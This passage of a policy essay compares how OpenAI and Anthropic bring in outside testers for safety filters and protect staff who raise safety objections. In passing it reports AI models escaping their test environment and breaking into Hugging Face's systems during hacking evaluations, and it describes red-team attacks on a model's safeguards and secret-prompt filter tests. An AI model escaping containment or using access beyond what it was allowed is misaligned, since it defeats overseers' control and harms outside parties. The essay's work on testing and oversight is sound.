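Both companies use outside testers but mostly decide for themselves when to involve them. OpenAI commissions outside tests of its safeguards if it thinks a release warrants them and good testing is available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The Trust can also request a review. Anthropic has separately announced that it is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates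 AI models, access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. That would help with new models, but a company can loosen a filter months after release, when the evaluators have moved on to the next model.

A full outside review would be too slow for many filter changes. Anthropic asks reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days. If the biology filter had needed the same review, users would have waited 89 days for the correction instead of 59. The Codex rollback would have taken 34 days instead of four, and developers would probably have switched off the automated reviewer long before then.

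A narrower test could be much faster. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, an amount of work a small team could do in a week. For a severe harm, an outside tester could run a standing set of secret prompts on the old and new filters and report whether the new one misses more of them. The company would not have to wait for another test before restoring any version that had recently passed.

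Testing also carries risks. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Testing a filter is safer because the filter stays on, but outside testers still learn which attacks succeed, so they need good security and a legal duty to keep those attacks confidential.

### Protection for staff who object

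Employees may be the only people who know a safeguard has weakened. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern and, with some limits, request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations.

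Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid companies to lie about following their frameworks or to punish employees who raise concerns about violations. SB 53 includes versions of both rules. Its rule against retaliation covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.

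These protections would have given little help to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt "off". They had no violation to report and no evidence of a catastrophe, and OpenAI had heard their warning but given it too little weight. A simpler rule would have helped more, one that requires whoever overrules a safety objection to record it, with their name and reasons, before the change goes out. This takes a few minutes, though it could lead cautious employees to object to everything or make managers reluctant to ask for employees' views.

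Staff also need enough information to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company said that as it grew, some details had become too sensitive to circulate widely. The change is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now compare the full description of a safeguard with what the company does.
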